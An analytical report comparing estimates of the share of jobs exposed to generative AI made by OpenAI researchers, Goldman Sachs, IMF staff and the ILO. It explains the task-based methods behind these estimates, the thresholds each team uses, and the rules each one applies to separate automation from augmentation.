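# How the ILO's estimates of jobs exposed to generative AI compare with those of OpenAI, Goldman Sachs and the IMF

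## The five estimates and the idea of exposure

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, computer code or other material on request. Interest in it rose sharply after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months economists were trying to estimate how much of the world's paid work such software could do or speed up. This report compares five of their estimates, made between 2023 and 2025. One is by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, one is by economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and one is by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and advises them on economic policy. The other two are from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work.

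The headline figures range from 0.4 percent to 80 percent. A good part of that spread comes from the teams counting different things as "exposure", which is roughly the degree to which AI could do, or greatly speed up, the tasks of a job.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

All five estimates use an idea that labour economists had already applied to computers and robots for about twenty years. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a new technology usually takes over or changes some of them and leaves the rest alone. The researchers therefore start with a list of the tasks in each occupation. People, an AI model or both rate what AI could do with each task, and the researchers combine these ratings into a score for the occupation. They then use the number of people in each occupation to calculate totals for the whole workforce. The IMF's staff used a variant that rates the human abilities a job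 needs, such as understanding written text, instead of its tasks.

Estimates of exposure for the same set of jobs can differ widely depending on how a team adds up the exposed tasks. In an invented economy of 100 workers, 20 are clerks with 60 percent of their tasks exposed, 40 are shop assistants with 25 percent, and 40 are farm labourers with none. If a team counts the workers in occupations where at least half the tasks are exposed, the result is 20 percent. If the threshold is a tenth of the tasks, the result is 60 percent. If the team adds up the exposed work itself, without a threshold, the total is equivalent to 22 full-time jobs, 12 from the clerks and 10 from the shop assistants.

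American researchers mostly take their lists of tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks, activities and abilities they involve. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI study, uses a version with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, or about 19 per occupation. That version also groups tasks under 2,087 broader work activities, but the individual tasks are useful because those within one activity can differ in how much of the work can be done at a computer. In one of the paper's examples, the activity of executing financial transactions includes both e-mailing confirmation of a sale, which an online merchant can do entirely at a computer, and cashing cheques for gamblers, which requires a casino cashier to be at the counter.

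O\*NET describes American jobs, though, and most countries do not count their workers by its categories. International comparisons use ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, which has ten major groups (managers, clerical support workers and so on) and 436 occupations at its most detailed level. Its task lists are shorter than O\*NET's. *Generative AI and jobs*, a set of slides by the ILO economist Berg (2024), gives a total of 3,123 tasks, about seven per occupation. But ISCO-08 can be used to compare more countries, because the ILO holds employment figures by ISCO-08 group for well over a hundred of them.

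Researchers who use this approach acknowledge its weaknesses. Eloundou and colleagues write that it is unclear how far an occupation can be broken down into tasks. A list of tasks may omit some of what makes a person competent, and some tasks can only begin once others are finished. They concede that if the breakdown misrepresents how people work, most of their analysis fails. Estimates that span countries face a further problem. *Gen-AI*, the IMF study by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024), assumes that people in the same occupation do much the same things everywhere, and that the tasks in each occupation stay as they are. The first assumption looks doubtful. In *Disruption without Dividend*, an ILO paper that draws on skills surveys from 46 countries, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) found that workers in developing countries do substantially less analytical work than people with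 the same job title in rich ones. Exposure figures for poorer countries are therefore probably too high.

### Exposure and job loss

A task rating is a technical judgment about whether an AI system could do a task or greatly reduce the time it takes. It doesn't cover whether an employer will pay for the system, whether the law will allow it and customers will accept it, or what the worker will do with the hours saved. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact, and they deliberately leave open whether AI would help the worker or displace them. They also don't predict how fast firms will adopt the technology.

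Berg devoted a slide to the point, "Exposure ≠ Impact", and wrote on a later one that the real impact would be "much less" than the share of the workforce potentially affected. The distinction is a matter of definition and seems plainly right, but "much less" is a forecast that does not follow from the method. An exposure figure is an upper limit on the effect only if AI does not improve, and Eloundou and colleagues warned in 2023 that AI might later be able to do tasks that then seemed beyond it.

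The Goldman Sachs estimate is the best-known case of exposure being confused with job loss. In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues wrote in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. IBTimes UK soon ran the headline *Experts claim AI set to eliminate 300 million jobs*, although its article quoted the bank's own sentence, which used the word "expose". Digital Trends went further in the body of *ChatGPT could threaten 300 million jobs around the world*, writing that up to 300 million full-time jobs "could be lost", as much as 18 percent of the global workforce.

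That version mistakes exposure for job loss and an amount of work for a number of workers. The bank's economists had estimated that AI could automate 18 percent of the world's work, and their 300 million is a number of full-time equivalents, each equal to the work in one full-time job. If AI could take over a quarter of the work in each of four jobs, that would count as one full-time equivalent, but all four people would still have three quarters of their work to do. Their employer might then decide that three people are enough, or might keep all four, and the estimate doesn't cover that decision. Goldman Sachs warns in its own web summary, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, that not all of the automated work will turn into layoffs.

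The bank's language gave the journalists some basis for their reading. On the first page of its report, the bank says generative AI could substitute for up to a fourth of current work, and it warns of "significant disruption" to the labour market. A hurried reader could easily take that for a forecast of mass unemployment.

Gmyrek and colleagues collect several early findings that point to a connection between exposure and job loss. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13 percent relative to that of peers in less exposed ones. The drop remained when they controlled for conditions at the firm. Demirci and colleagues found that job postings for writing, coding and similar work fell by 21 percent relative to postings for manual work. Both results compare one group with another, so they don't measure total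 job losses across an economy and can't be used to convert 300 million exposed full-time equivalents into a number of redundancies. They do suggest that losses would appear first where exposure scores are high.

### Who made the estimates

*GPTs are GPTs*, the OpenAI study, came first. Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Pamela Mishkin worked at OpenAI (Manning also at the research organisation OpenResearch) and Daniel Rock at the University of Pennsylvania. They posted the study as a preprint in March 2023, revised it that August, and later published a version in the journal *Science*. In the August preprint, human raters put 3 percent of US workers in jobs with over half their tasks exposed to a language model on its own, and up to 49 percent when they also counted other software built around the model. The corresponding figures in the *Science* version are 1.8 percent and just over 46 percent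 of jobs.

Goldman Sachs' report, dated 26 March 2023, is a research note for investors, with a notice on the cover that they should treat it as only one factor in their decisions. Its jobs estimate is a step towards a forecast of how much AI could add to productivity and economic output. The bank used the estimate the same way in a later forecast, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*. In it, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, who also worked on the 2023 report, start from the finding that AI could automate around 25 percent of labour tasks in advanced economies.

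The ILO's first estimate followed later in 2023. In *Generative AI and jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2023) set out to cover the whole world and reported results by countries' income level. They predicted that generative AI would mostly augment occupations and that comparatively few were open to automation. The paper is part of the ILO's working paper series, in which researchers present work in progress and invite comments, and the opinions in it are the authors' own.

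Much the same is true of the IMF estimate of January 2024, which comes from a Staff Discussion Note by Cazzaniga and seven colleagues. Under the disclaimer on its publication page, readers should attribute the views to the authors and not to the IMF, its Executive Board or its management, so "the IMF estimates" is imprecise. Cazzaniga and colleagues took their exposure scores from the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), which Felten, Raj and Seamans had built by linking AI applications to human abilities. They then applied the scores to 142 countries, using the ILO's employment data.

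In May 2025 the ILO replaced its 2023 measure with a new index, developed with NASK, Poland's National Research Institute. The ILO's press release, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, again names Paweł Gmyrek as lead author. This time his team worked from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's national classification of occupations and combined a survey of 1,640 workers with expert review and AI scoring. The index sorts exposed occupations into four levels, called gradients, with Gradient 4 the highest.

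All four institutions have an interest in the subject. OpenAI sells the kind of model whose reach its researchers were measuring, and many of the human ratings came from contractors who had already reviewed model outputs for the company. Goldman Sachs's clients include investors, who have a use for a story about growth. Governments, employers and trade unions jointly run the ILO, and its 2025 press release follows the numbers directly with a call for those three groups to negotiate over AI. The IMF gives policy advice, and its staff's note ends with a good deal of it. It is hard to say which way these interests would push an estimate. A high figure is good advertising for OpenAI's product, for instance, but it also helps people who want to argue for regulating it. Readers can inspect the choices each team made in scoring and counting, but not its motives.

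### The headline figures

The table gives the most often quoted figures. "Threshold" means the minimum an occupation must meet for its workers to count as exposed.

| Estimate | Headline figure | Unit | Threshold | Countries covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI study, 2023 (Eloundou and colleagues) | 80 percent | Workers | At least 10 percent of the occupation's tasks exposed | United States |
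| OpenAI study, 2023 | 19 percent | Workers | At least half of the occupation's tasks exposed | United States |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 (Hatzius and colleagues) | One quarter | Work tasks | None; exposed work added up across all jobs | United States and Europe |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 300 million | Full-time equivalents | None | World, extrapolated from the US and Europe |
| ILO, 2023 (Gmyrek and colleagues) | 5.5 percent | Jobs | Automation potential: nearly all tasks score high | High-income countries |
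| ILO, 2023 | 0.4 percent | Jobs | Automation potential | Low-income countries |
| IMF staff, 2024 (Cazzaniga and colleagues) | 40 percent | Jobs | Occupation scores above the median on the AIOE | World (142 countries) |
| IMF staff, 2024 | 60 percent | Jobs | Occupation scores above the median on the AIOE | Advanced economies |
| ILO, 2025 (ILO) | 25 percent | Jobs | Occupation falls in any of the four gradients | World |
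| ILO, 2025 (figure from a summary by Párraga Pérez) | 3.3 percent | Jobs | Occupation falls in Gradient 4 | World |

The last figure comes from *Generative AI and Jobs* (Párraga Pérez, 2025), a short summary of the new index, published on a European Union website about digital skills.

The 80 and 19 percent in the first two rows come from the same set of ratings with two different thresholds. Newspapers that print only the larger figure leave out that it includes workers with as little as a tenth of their tasks exposed. The ILO's 2023 figure of 5.5 percent counts only occupations where AI could do nearly everything, while its 2025 figure of 25 percent also includes those where AI could do some tasks and would leave the rest to people, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth in exposure over two years. The 25 percent is a worldwide figure, and Gmyrek and colleagues report that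 the 2025 index puts exposure at 34 percent of jobs in high-income countries and 11 percent in low-income ones.

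## How each study decides that a task or job is exposed

Each of these figures depends on a rule for deciding when AI can do enough of a task or job for it to count as exposed. OpenAI's researchers asked whether AI would halve the time a task takes. The ILO's researchers asked GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in March 2023, how far such technology could automate the task. Goldman Sachs's economists worked from broad types of work activity, and the IMF's staff from human abilities, rather than rating individual tasks.

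### Time saved or work automated

In the OpenAI study a task is exposed if a language model would let a worker finish it in half the time or less, at the same quality. "The same quality" means that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that the worker had help. Raters used three main labels:

- **E1 (direct exposure):** the model halves the time on its own, through ChatGPT or a similar web page.
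- **E2:** the model alone would fall short, but developers could build software on top of it that would halve the time.
- **E0 (no exposure):** AI saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.

Tasks that need AI to handle images had their own label, which the researchers merged with E2 in their analysis. Eloundou and colleagues admit that the 50 percent threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it partly because raters could apply it easily, and set it high because they guessed that real savings would be smaller than the ratings implied.

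They then calculate three scores for each occupation from the shares of its tasks that are E1 and E2:

- alpha = E1
- beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- zeta = E1 + E2

If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, two of them E1 and four E2, its alpha is 0.2, its beta 0.4 and its zeta 0.6. Beta gives E2 tasks half weight to allow for the investment that the extra software would need. That weight was chosen by convention rather than measured, and the 80 and 19 percent figures both depend on it. In the human ratings, the average occupation has an alpha of 0.14 and a zeta of 0.46, so about 70 percent of zeta comes from tasks that depend on software that still had to be built.

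For the ILO's 2023 estimate, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond also used GPT-4 as a rater, but without the time test. They sent it each of the 3,123 tasks in ISCO-08 and asked for "a score of potential automation" between 0 and 1, with a short justification. They didn't explain in the prompt what a score of 0.3 or 0.6 meant. They later classed scores below 0.25 as very low, 0.25 to 0.5 as low, 0.5 to 0.75 as medium and above 0.75 as high.

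For primary school teachers, GPT-4 gave preparing lesson plans a score of 0.60, with the justification that AI can draft a plan but a teacher still has to fit it to the pupils. Instructing children got 0.30, organising sports, concerts and excursions got 0.25, and maintaining discipline and attending staff meetings got 0.15 each. These five scores average 0.29. An occupation's score is the unweighted average of all its task scores because ISCO-08 has no figures for how long each task takes, so attending staff meetings counts as much as instructing children.

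The two rules can treat the same task differently. If a chatbot halves the time a teacher spends on lesson plans, the OpenAI study classes the task as E1 and counts it in full. In the ILO study, GPT-4 lowered the task's score to 0.60 because the teacher still makes the decisions.

### How far the raters agree

OpenAI's researchers collected ratings from people and from an early version of GPT-4. The people knew AI well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and they usually rated an activity without knowing which job it belonged to. On the beta measure, people and GPT-4 agreed on 65.6 percent of labels, with a correlation of 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation).

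The human raters and GPT-4 agreed only weakly on alpha, which addresses the study's most basic question of what a chatbot can do by itself. They agreed 80.8 percent of the time, but the correlation was only 0.22. Both had put about one task in seven in E1, and two raters who each picked one task in seven at random would agree about 75 percent of the time, mostly on tasks that neither had picked. The published shares imply that GPT-4 gave an E1 to only about a third of the tasks that people had put there.

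GPT-4's ratings also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Eloundou and colleagues gave it two versions of the instructions, its beta labels matched on 76 percent of tasks. Both people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks where several people would have to change their habits (such as negotiations), tasks where rules or norms call for human judgment, and tasks that older software already does. The researchers treat neither the human ratings nor GPT-4's as the truth.

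GPT-4 and human raters agree much more on whole occupations than on single tasks, because some of the errors on single tasks cancel out. But errors in the same direction don't cancel. On the zeta measure, GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed, while people rated only 15 that way.

Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond cite the OpenAI study as evidence that GPT-4's task ratings are close to experts', but the alpha result hardly supports this. They also picked five tasks at random and had GPT-4 score each one 100 times. Cutting and washing hair averaged 0.06, for example, and checking payment records averaged 0.73. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around their average, was never above 0.05.

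This shows that GPT-4 gives much the same answer when asked the same question again. It doesn't show that the answer is right, because all 100 scores come from one model with the same training and could all share the same error. Testing accuracy would require an outside standard, such as timing people at the task with and without AI. Some scores do look wrong. GPT-4 gave 0.80 to addressing envelopes by hand, a strange result for software that produces text.

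The ILO team reviewed the scores by hand and found no consistent bias in one direction. But they also argue that GPT-4's scores probably reflect the optimism of earlier automation studies, and they present their results as an upper bound. Another check gives some reason for caution, because when GPT-4 wrote its own list of ten tasks for each occupation, it scored them higher on the whole than the official tasks. The researchers attribute this to the vaguer wording of GPT-4's tasks.

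The 2025 index relies less on a single model because it also draws on experts and a survey of workers from all the major occupational groups. It has about 70 tasks for each ISCO-08 occupation, ten times as many as in 2023. Gmyrek and colleagues describe the scores as the "perceived technical feasibility" of automating a task with generative AI.

The word "perceived" matters here. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), warns about an earlier survey of this kind that workers may misjudge automation because they fear for their jobs or don't know what AI can do. The new index is still a clear improvement, since it allowed a comparison of three sources of judgment. But the scores are for tasks in Polish jobs, and the ILO applies them to the whole world.

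### Work activities and abilities

Goldman Sachs used a much coarser method. O\*NET lists 39 broad work activities, such as getting information or scheduling work, and rates how difficult each one is in a given occupation, on a scale from 1 to 7. After reviewing the literature on likely uses of generative AI, Goldman Sachs classed 13 of the 39 as exposed, assuming that AI could handle them up to level 4.

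For analysing data, a level 4 task is something like working out the interest cost of financing a new building. Analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital is level 6, which is beyond what they assumed AI could do. They weighted the activities by importance and complexity to estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could replace. They then ruled out automation in any job with a significant share of outdoor or physical work.

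Hatzius and colleagues tested these assumptions on the US figure:

| Scenario | Share of US work exposed |
|---|---|
| Much less powerful AI (level 2) | 14 percent |
| Slightly less powerful AI | 20 percent |
| Baseline (level 4) | 25 percent |
| Slightly more powerful AI | 26 percent |
| Much more powerful AI (level 6) | 27 percent |
| AI combined with robotics, so that it can do physical tasks | 35 percent |

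Raising the limit from level 4 to level 6 adds only two percentage points to the estimate, which suggests that few jobs involve much work above level 4 in the 13 activities. The choice of those activities and the exclusion of physical jobs probably affect the estimate far more. The scenarios vary the exclusion of physical jobs but keep the same 13 activities.

AIOE, the index behind the IMF's figures, links ten applications of AI to 52 human abilities. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, Felten, Raj and Seamans used assessments of AI's progress in each application by experts at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, then judged how closely each application related to abilities such as inductive reasoning or a steady hand. An occupation scores high if the abilities it depends on are closely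 related to the AI applications.

The applications include image recognition as well as language modelling, so the index covers more than generative AI. A job can score high because of software that recognises objects in pictures but generates nothing. The IMF's figures would therefore be hard to compare with the other four even if all the teams counted workers in the same way.

The IMF's cut-off is harder to interpret. Cazzaniga and colleagues call an occupation highly exposed if its score is above the median for all occupations, and they acknowledge that the index has only a relative meaning. If AI improved so much that every score doubled, the same occupations would still count as highly exposed. The IMF's figure of 60 percent for advanced economies is therefore the share of workers in the more exposed half of occupations, and it doesn't measure how much of their work AI can do.

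### The occupations that score highest

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues matched several indices to the same list of US occupations and picked out the top five in each. The table uses their results for three of the estimates and the bank's own figures for the fourth.

| Estimate | Highest exposure |
|---|---|
| OpenAI study | Survey researchers, interpreters and translators, public relations specialists, writers and authors, animal scientists |
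| ILO, 2023 | Data entry keyers, word processors and typists, billing clerks, new accounts clerks, loan clerks |
| Goldman Sachs | Office and administrative support (46 percent of work), legal (44 percent), architecture and engineering (37 percent) |
| AIOE, used by the IMF's staff | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners, actuaries, budget analysts, procurement clerks |

Clerical work scores high in all four studies. Everything on the ILO's list is clerical work, and Goldman Sachs ranks it first. In the OpenAI study, GPT-4 gave correspondence clerks an alpha of 95 percent. The IMF's staff describe clerical workers as very exposed.

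The estimates differ much more for professionals. In the ILO's 2023 scores, 24 percent of clerical tasks are highly exposed and another 58 percent have medium exposure. In every other major group, including professionals, at most 4 percent of tasks are highly exposed and at most 25 percent have medium exposure. But human raters in the OpenAI study gave mathematicians, tax preparers and financial quantitative analysts a zeta of 100 percent, and IMF staff put lawyers, surgeons and judges in the highly exposed group.

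Most of this gap probably arises because the teams asked different questions. AI can greatly speed up much professional work, such as the teacher's lesson plan, but somebody has to check and adapt the result. Such work counts as exposed under a time test or an index of related abilities, but it gets a middling score when the question is about automation. The ILO's finding that clerical work is uniquely exposed concerns automation, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's high scores for writers and analysts.

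### What later reviews found

The reviews find that the indices agree on the general direction but on few of the details. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calculated each index's correlation with wages, which is 0.54 for AIOE, 0.42 for the OpenAI study and 0.28 for the ILO's 2023 scores. In all three, better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed. Frey and Osborne's influential index, which predates generative AI, shows the opposite pattern, with a correlation of −0.56. However, the five most exposed occupations vary substantially between indices.

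The Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, compared twelve indices in 2025 and came to a similar view. According to Gmyrek and colleagues, it found that scores vary widely with the task data, the measure of AI's abilities and how a team links the two. The studies of generative AI nevertheless agree that clerical, professional and managerial jobs are the most exposed. The think tank also criticised the heavy use of American task lists. Gmyrek and colleagues reply that the 2025 ILO index avoids this fault and also captures variation between tasks within an occupation. Both points are correct, though Gmyrek is not a neutral judge because he led the work on that index.

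del Rio-Chanona and colleagues are harder on scores that come from AI models. They argue that a model may misjudge its own abilities and may simply repeat the dominant opinions in its training data. They add that human experts haven't validated the scores and that almost no team has checked whether a different model gives the same answers. Three of the five reviewers work at the ILO, whose 2023 scores are among their targets.

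The criticism fits those 2023 scores well but is less fair to the OpenAI study, whose main results are its human ratings. The ILO partly addressed it in its 2025 index by involving workers and experts. Work by Yin and colleagues supports the concern about relying on one model. It shows that exposure scores differ substantially depending on which model produces them, and is cited in a paper on AI and employment that Dominski, Boes and Lee revised in November 2026.

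### How the 2023 scores have aged

The raters of 2023 had much weaker AI in mind than the systems people use in late 2026. OpenAI's raters considered models like those then available through ChatGPT, which belonged to the GPT-3.5 family and worked with text and code. Felten, Raj and Seamans published versions of AIOE even earlier, in 2018 and 2021. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025) date the wide use of reasoning models at work to January 2025. They date the wide use of AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps with software tools, to January 2026. They write that any assessment of what AI can do is soon out of date, and they rate the same tasks again for each stage.

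Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven AI models rate 18,796 O\*NET tasks under OpenAI's time test, assuming a 2026 system that can reason, plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software through the worker's own account. In the version they compare most closely with GPT-4's 2023 labels, six of the seven models put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4's 13.5 percent. However, all seven put fewer tasks in the group that needs extra software or image abilities, with 12 to 24 percent compared with GPT-4's 41.4 percent.

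The lower average in that version results from the prompt and doesn't show that exposure has fallen. The prompt also gave the models news and research passages, facts about working conditions, and an instruction to label each task by the step that takes up most of the time. This material lowered the seven models' average task score from 0.465 to 0.311, compared with GPT-4's 0.348. Mouchel and colleagues point out that their labels differ from the 2023 ones in definitions, models and prompt all at once. The seven models are also fairly small ones that anyone can download, so they were rating what more capable systems could do.

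The ranking of occupations by exposure has changed less than the overall level of exposure. After Mouchel and colleagues adjusted their scores towards recorded use of Anthropic's Claude models, the rank correlation with the 2023 scores was 0.91. Some scores still changed a lot. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. The rank correlation is only 0.54 if direct exposure alone is counted, so much of the ranking's apparent stability depends on giving half weight to exposure that requires extra software.

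The same paper comes close to testing the ratings' accuracy by comparing them with how people use Claude. Among tasks that GPT-4 had rated as at least partly exposed in 2023, its labels were little better than chance at separating those that people bring to Claude from those they don't. The new ratings did better, but not by a wide margin. Claude use is an imperfect standard, since people may do a task with other software or may not have tried AI on it yet.

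Goldman Sachs's limit at level 4 is clearly too low for the AI of late 2026, but the bank calculated that raising it to level 6 would barely change the total. The IMF's share of exposed jobs can't rise as AI improves unless the ranking of occupations by exposure changes or workers change occupations. That ranking seems to have held up fairly well. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, a 2026 paper, reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between its new index for AI agents and AIOE across 193 occupations, although the two indices are built in similar ways.

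## Automation or augmentation: how exposed jobs are divided

When AI can do much of the work in a job, the employer may need fewer people (automation), or the same people may get more done with AI's help (augmentation). An exposure score doesn't show which will happen. The ILO, Goldman Sachs and the IMF's staff therefore each added a rule for dividing exposed jobs, and the rules differ enough that the same job can be classed under automation by one and augmentation by another.

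### Why the OpenAI study doesn't divide them

Eloundou and colleagues don't divide exposed jobs into automated and augmented ones, because the outcome also depends on social, economic and regulatory factors that they didn't measure. Suppose AI lets an agency's translators work twice as fast. The agency needs only half of them if orders stay the same, but all of them if lower prices double its orders, and the translation task gets the same exposure rating in both cases.

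They also suggest that AI might augment a job first and automate it later. Writers, for example, might become freelancers before AI takes over their work entirely. Whether a job should be labeled augmented or automated would then depend on the year. This is a defensible reason not to divide exposed jobs, but without the division the study is hard to use for anyone planning retraining or unemployment insurance, who needs to know which workers are likely to lose their jobs.

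### The ILO's average and spread

For the ILO's 2023 estimate, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond looked at how much the task scores vary within an occupation. If nearly all the tasks score high, little remains for a person to do. If a few score high and the rest low, AI can take over those few and the job still needs a person. The researchers used the mean of an occupation's task scores, m, and their standard deviation, s:

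- Automation potential: m > 0.6 and m − s > 0.5
- Augmentation potential: m < 0.4 and m + s > 0.5

The midpoint of the scoring scale is 0.5. If m − s is above 0.5, even a task that scores one standard deviation below the average is in the upper half of the scale, so the high average doesn't come from a few very high scores. Requiring m + s to be above 0.5 keeps jobs with uniformly low scores out of the augmentation group, because a task one standard deviation above the average must then be in the upper half.

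The researchers left a wide gap between the two groups so that imprecise scores would not blur the distinction. They called the occupations in the gap "the big unknown". These generally have a high average and widely varying scores. An occupation with m = 0.65 and s = 0.2, for instance, has an m − s of 0.45, which is too low for the automation group, and an average far too high for the augmentation group. The researchers thought such jobs might move towards one of the two groups but would more likely evolve into new occupations.

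The "big unknown" group has 553 million workers, or 16.2 percent of world employment. The augmentation group is smaller, with at most 13.5 percent of employment at any level of national income. The ILO concludes that generative AI will mostly augment jobs by comparing the augmentation and automation groups, but it leaves out the big unknown, which is larger than either. If most of the jobs in the big unknown turned out to be open to automation, the ILO's conclusion would be wrong.

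The 2025 index still uses the mean and standard deviation, but sorts occupations into six categories. The table follows the descriptions on the ILO's web page about the index, *How might generative AI impact different occupations?*

| Category | Average exposure | Variation between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | Low | Low |
| Minimal exposure | Low | Moderate |
| Gradient 1 | Low | High |
| Gradient 2 | Moderate | High |
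| Gradient 3 | Significant | High |
| Gradient 4 | Highest | Low |

The main improvement in the new scale is that it removes the "big unknown" category. A job with a high average and widely varying task scores now falls in Gradient 3, where the ILO sees a growing potential for automation although some tasks remain less exposed. Small differences in scores also matter less. Under the 2023 rule, if a job's task scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, a rise in their average from 0.39 to 0.41 moved the job from "augmentation potential" to the "big unknown". On the new scale, a rise that crosses a boundary between gradients moves a job up only one level.

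Gmyrek and colleagues still distinguish automation from augmentation, though. They write that Gradients 1 and 2 lean towards augmentation and that Gradient 4 closely matches the traditional idea of automation risk. They also continue to assume that a person will keep a job whose tasks vary enough in exposure.

### Goldman Sachs's cut-off and the IMF's complementarity

Hatzius and colleagues classified jobs only by the share of their work that is exposed. They assumed, "for illustration", that AI would replace jobs with at least 50 percent of their tasks exposed, complement those with 10 to 49 percent, and leave the rest unaffected. On these assumptions, AI would replace 7 percent of current US jobs, complement 63 percent and leave 30 percent unaffected.

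These shares probably depend heavily on the cut-off. Most of the exposed occupations have 25 to 50 percent of their work exposed, so a cut-off of 40 percent could move many jobs from complemented to replaced. A job also wouldn't necessarily vanish if AI could do half of it, since somebody would still have to do the other half. An employer might merge two such jobs into one.

The IMF's staff considered the setting of a job as well as its exposure. Cazzaniga and colleagues took their measure of complementarity from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who built it in 2023 from O\*NET's data on working conditions and skills. In their slides, Cazzaniga and colleagues list six groups of items:

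- communication, such as speaking in public or face to face
- responsibility for outcomes and for other people's health
- physical conditions, such as working outdoors or close to others
- the consequences of errors, and how freely and how often the worker makes decisions
- how routine the work is
- the education, training and skills the job requires

Judges and clerks are both highly exposed, but they differ in complementarity. Society is unlikely to let an unsupervised AI system decide court cases, so Cazzaniga and colleagues expect AI to make judges more productive. Clerks have less of this protection, so AI is more likely to replace them. The table gives the shares of employment for each group of countries, and the last column is the share left after subtracting the two high-exposure groups.

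| Countries | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27 percent | 33 percent | 40 percent |
| Emerging market economies | 16 percent | 24 percent | 60 percent |
| Low-income countries | 8 percent | 18 percent | 74 percent |

This approach partly answers the OpenAI researchers' objection, because it accounts for social and legal limits on the use of AI. Its weakness is that "high" complementarity again means above the median, so about half of all occupations must count as low, however well law and custom protect them. That cutoff is one reason the IMF staff warn that AI may harm about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies.

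Cazzaniga and colleagues also note that the protection that high complementarity gives a job can change. In low-income countries with few trained doctors, for example, people may welcome medical consultations with AI. Even in jobs with high complementarity, employment can fall if each worker becomes so productive that employers need fewer workers.

### Two invented jobs

Suppose a records clerk has four tasks with scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. A care home manager also has four: drawing up the rota (0.7), answering letters (0.5), training staff (0.2) and comforting distressed residents (0.1).

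The clerk's scores have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The mean minus the standard deviation is 0.63, so the job has automation potential under the ILO's 2023 rule. The manager's scores have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.24. The mean plus the standard deviation is about 0.61, so the job has augmentation potential.

Applying Goldman Sachs's 50 percent cut-off to the ILO's scores requires a threshold for which scores count as exposed. If the threshold is 0.5, all of the clerk's tasks and two of the manager's four are exposed. Both jobs reach the cut-off, so both would count as replaced by AI. If the threshold is 0.6, only one of the manager's four tasks is exposed, and the job would count as complemented by AI. This conversion is only illustrative, because the bank worked from broad work activities and never used the ILO's scores.

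The task scores can't be used to judge complementarity. The manager's responsibility for other people's health would count towards high complementarity, and the clerk's routine work towards low complementarity. The IMF's approach would therefore probably lead to the same conclusions about these two jobs as the ILO's, though for different reasons.

### Whether a mix of tasks protects a job

The ILO's rule assumes that workers whose tasks differ widely in exposure will keep their jobs and use AI for part of the work. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues tested a similar assumption in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), using CVs and job postings from 2010 to 2023. They identified the AI applications each firm had developed and measured how closely these resembled its workers' tasks. For each occupation in each firm, they then calculated the average exposure of the tasks and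 how concentrated it was in a few of them.

Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and more productive than others, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. The researchers therefore looked at where firms had traditionally recruited. A firm with ties to a university that later produced many AI graduates could adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons that had little to do with the firm's own prospects.

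They found that an increase of one standard deviation in average exposure cut an occupation's share of the firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years. An equal increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5 percent. They attribute the gain to workers being able to move time from tasks such as filing expense reports to tasks that AI can't do.

Both results are in the direction the ILO's rule requires, but the protective effect is only about half as large as the harmful one. A job with varied tasks and a high average exposure score could still lose workers, which is a concern for jobs in the "big unknown" category and Gradient 3. The study didn't test the ILO's cut-offs, and its data largely predate generative AI. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore overstate its findings when they cite it as confirming that the exposure patterns are already visible in the labour market.

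The results also count against reading Goldman Sachs's cut-off literally. Within firms, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed. But firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which slightly more than offset the fall.

Newer evidence on the protective effect is weaker. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) applies similar measures to UK Civil Service vacancies after the release of ChatGPT. Higher average exposure was associated with fewer vacancies, and this was clear from the second year to the fourth. Each standard deviation of additional variation between tasks was associated with 3.5 percent more vacancies, but that estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

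The clearest falls in demand are in freelance work. According to Gmyrek and colleagues, Teutloff and co-authors found that after ChatGPT's launch, demand grew only in occupations that complement generative AI or are largely unexposed to it, and collapsed for writers and translators. In a review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, including Teutloff, put the falls on online labour markets at 20 to 50 percent for skills such as writing and translation. They also report lower demand for novices in roles that AI complements, so augmentation may not help everyone in an occupation.

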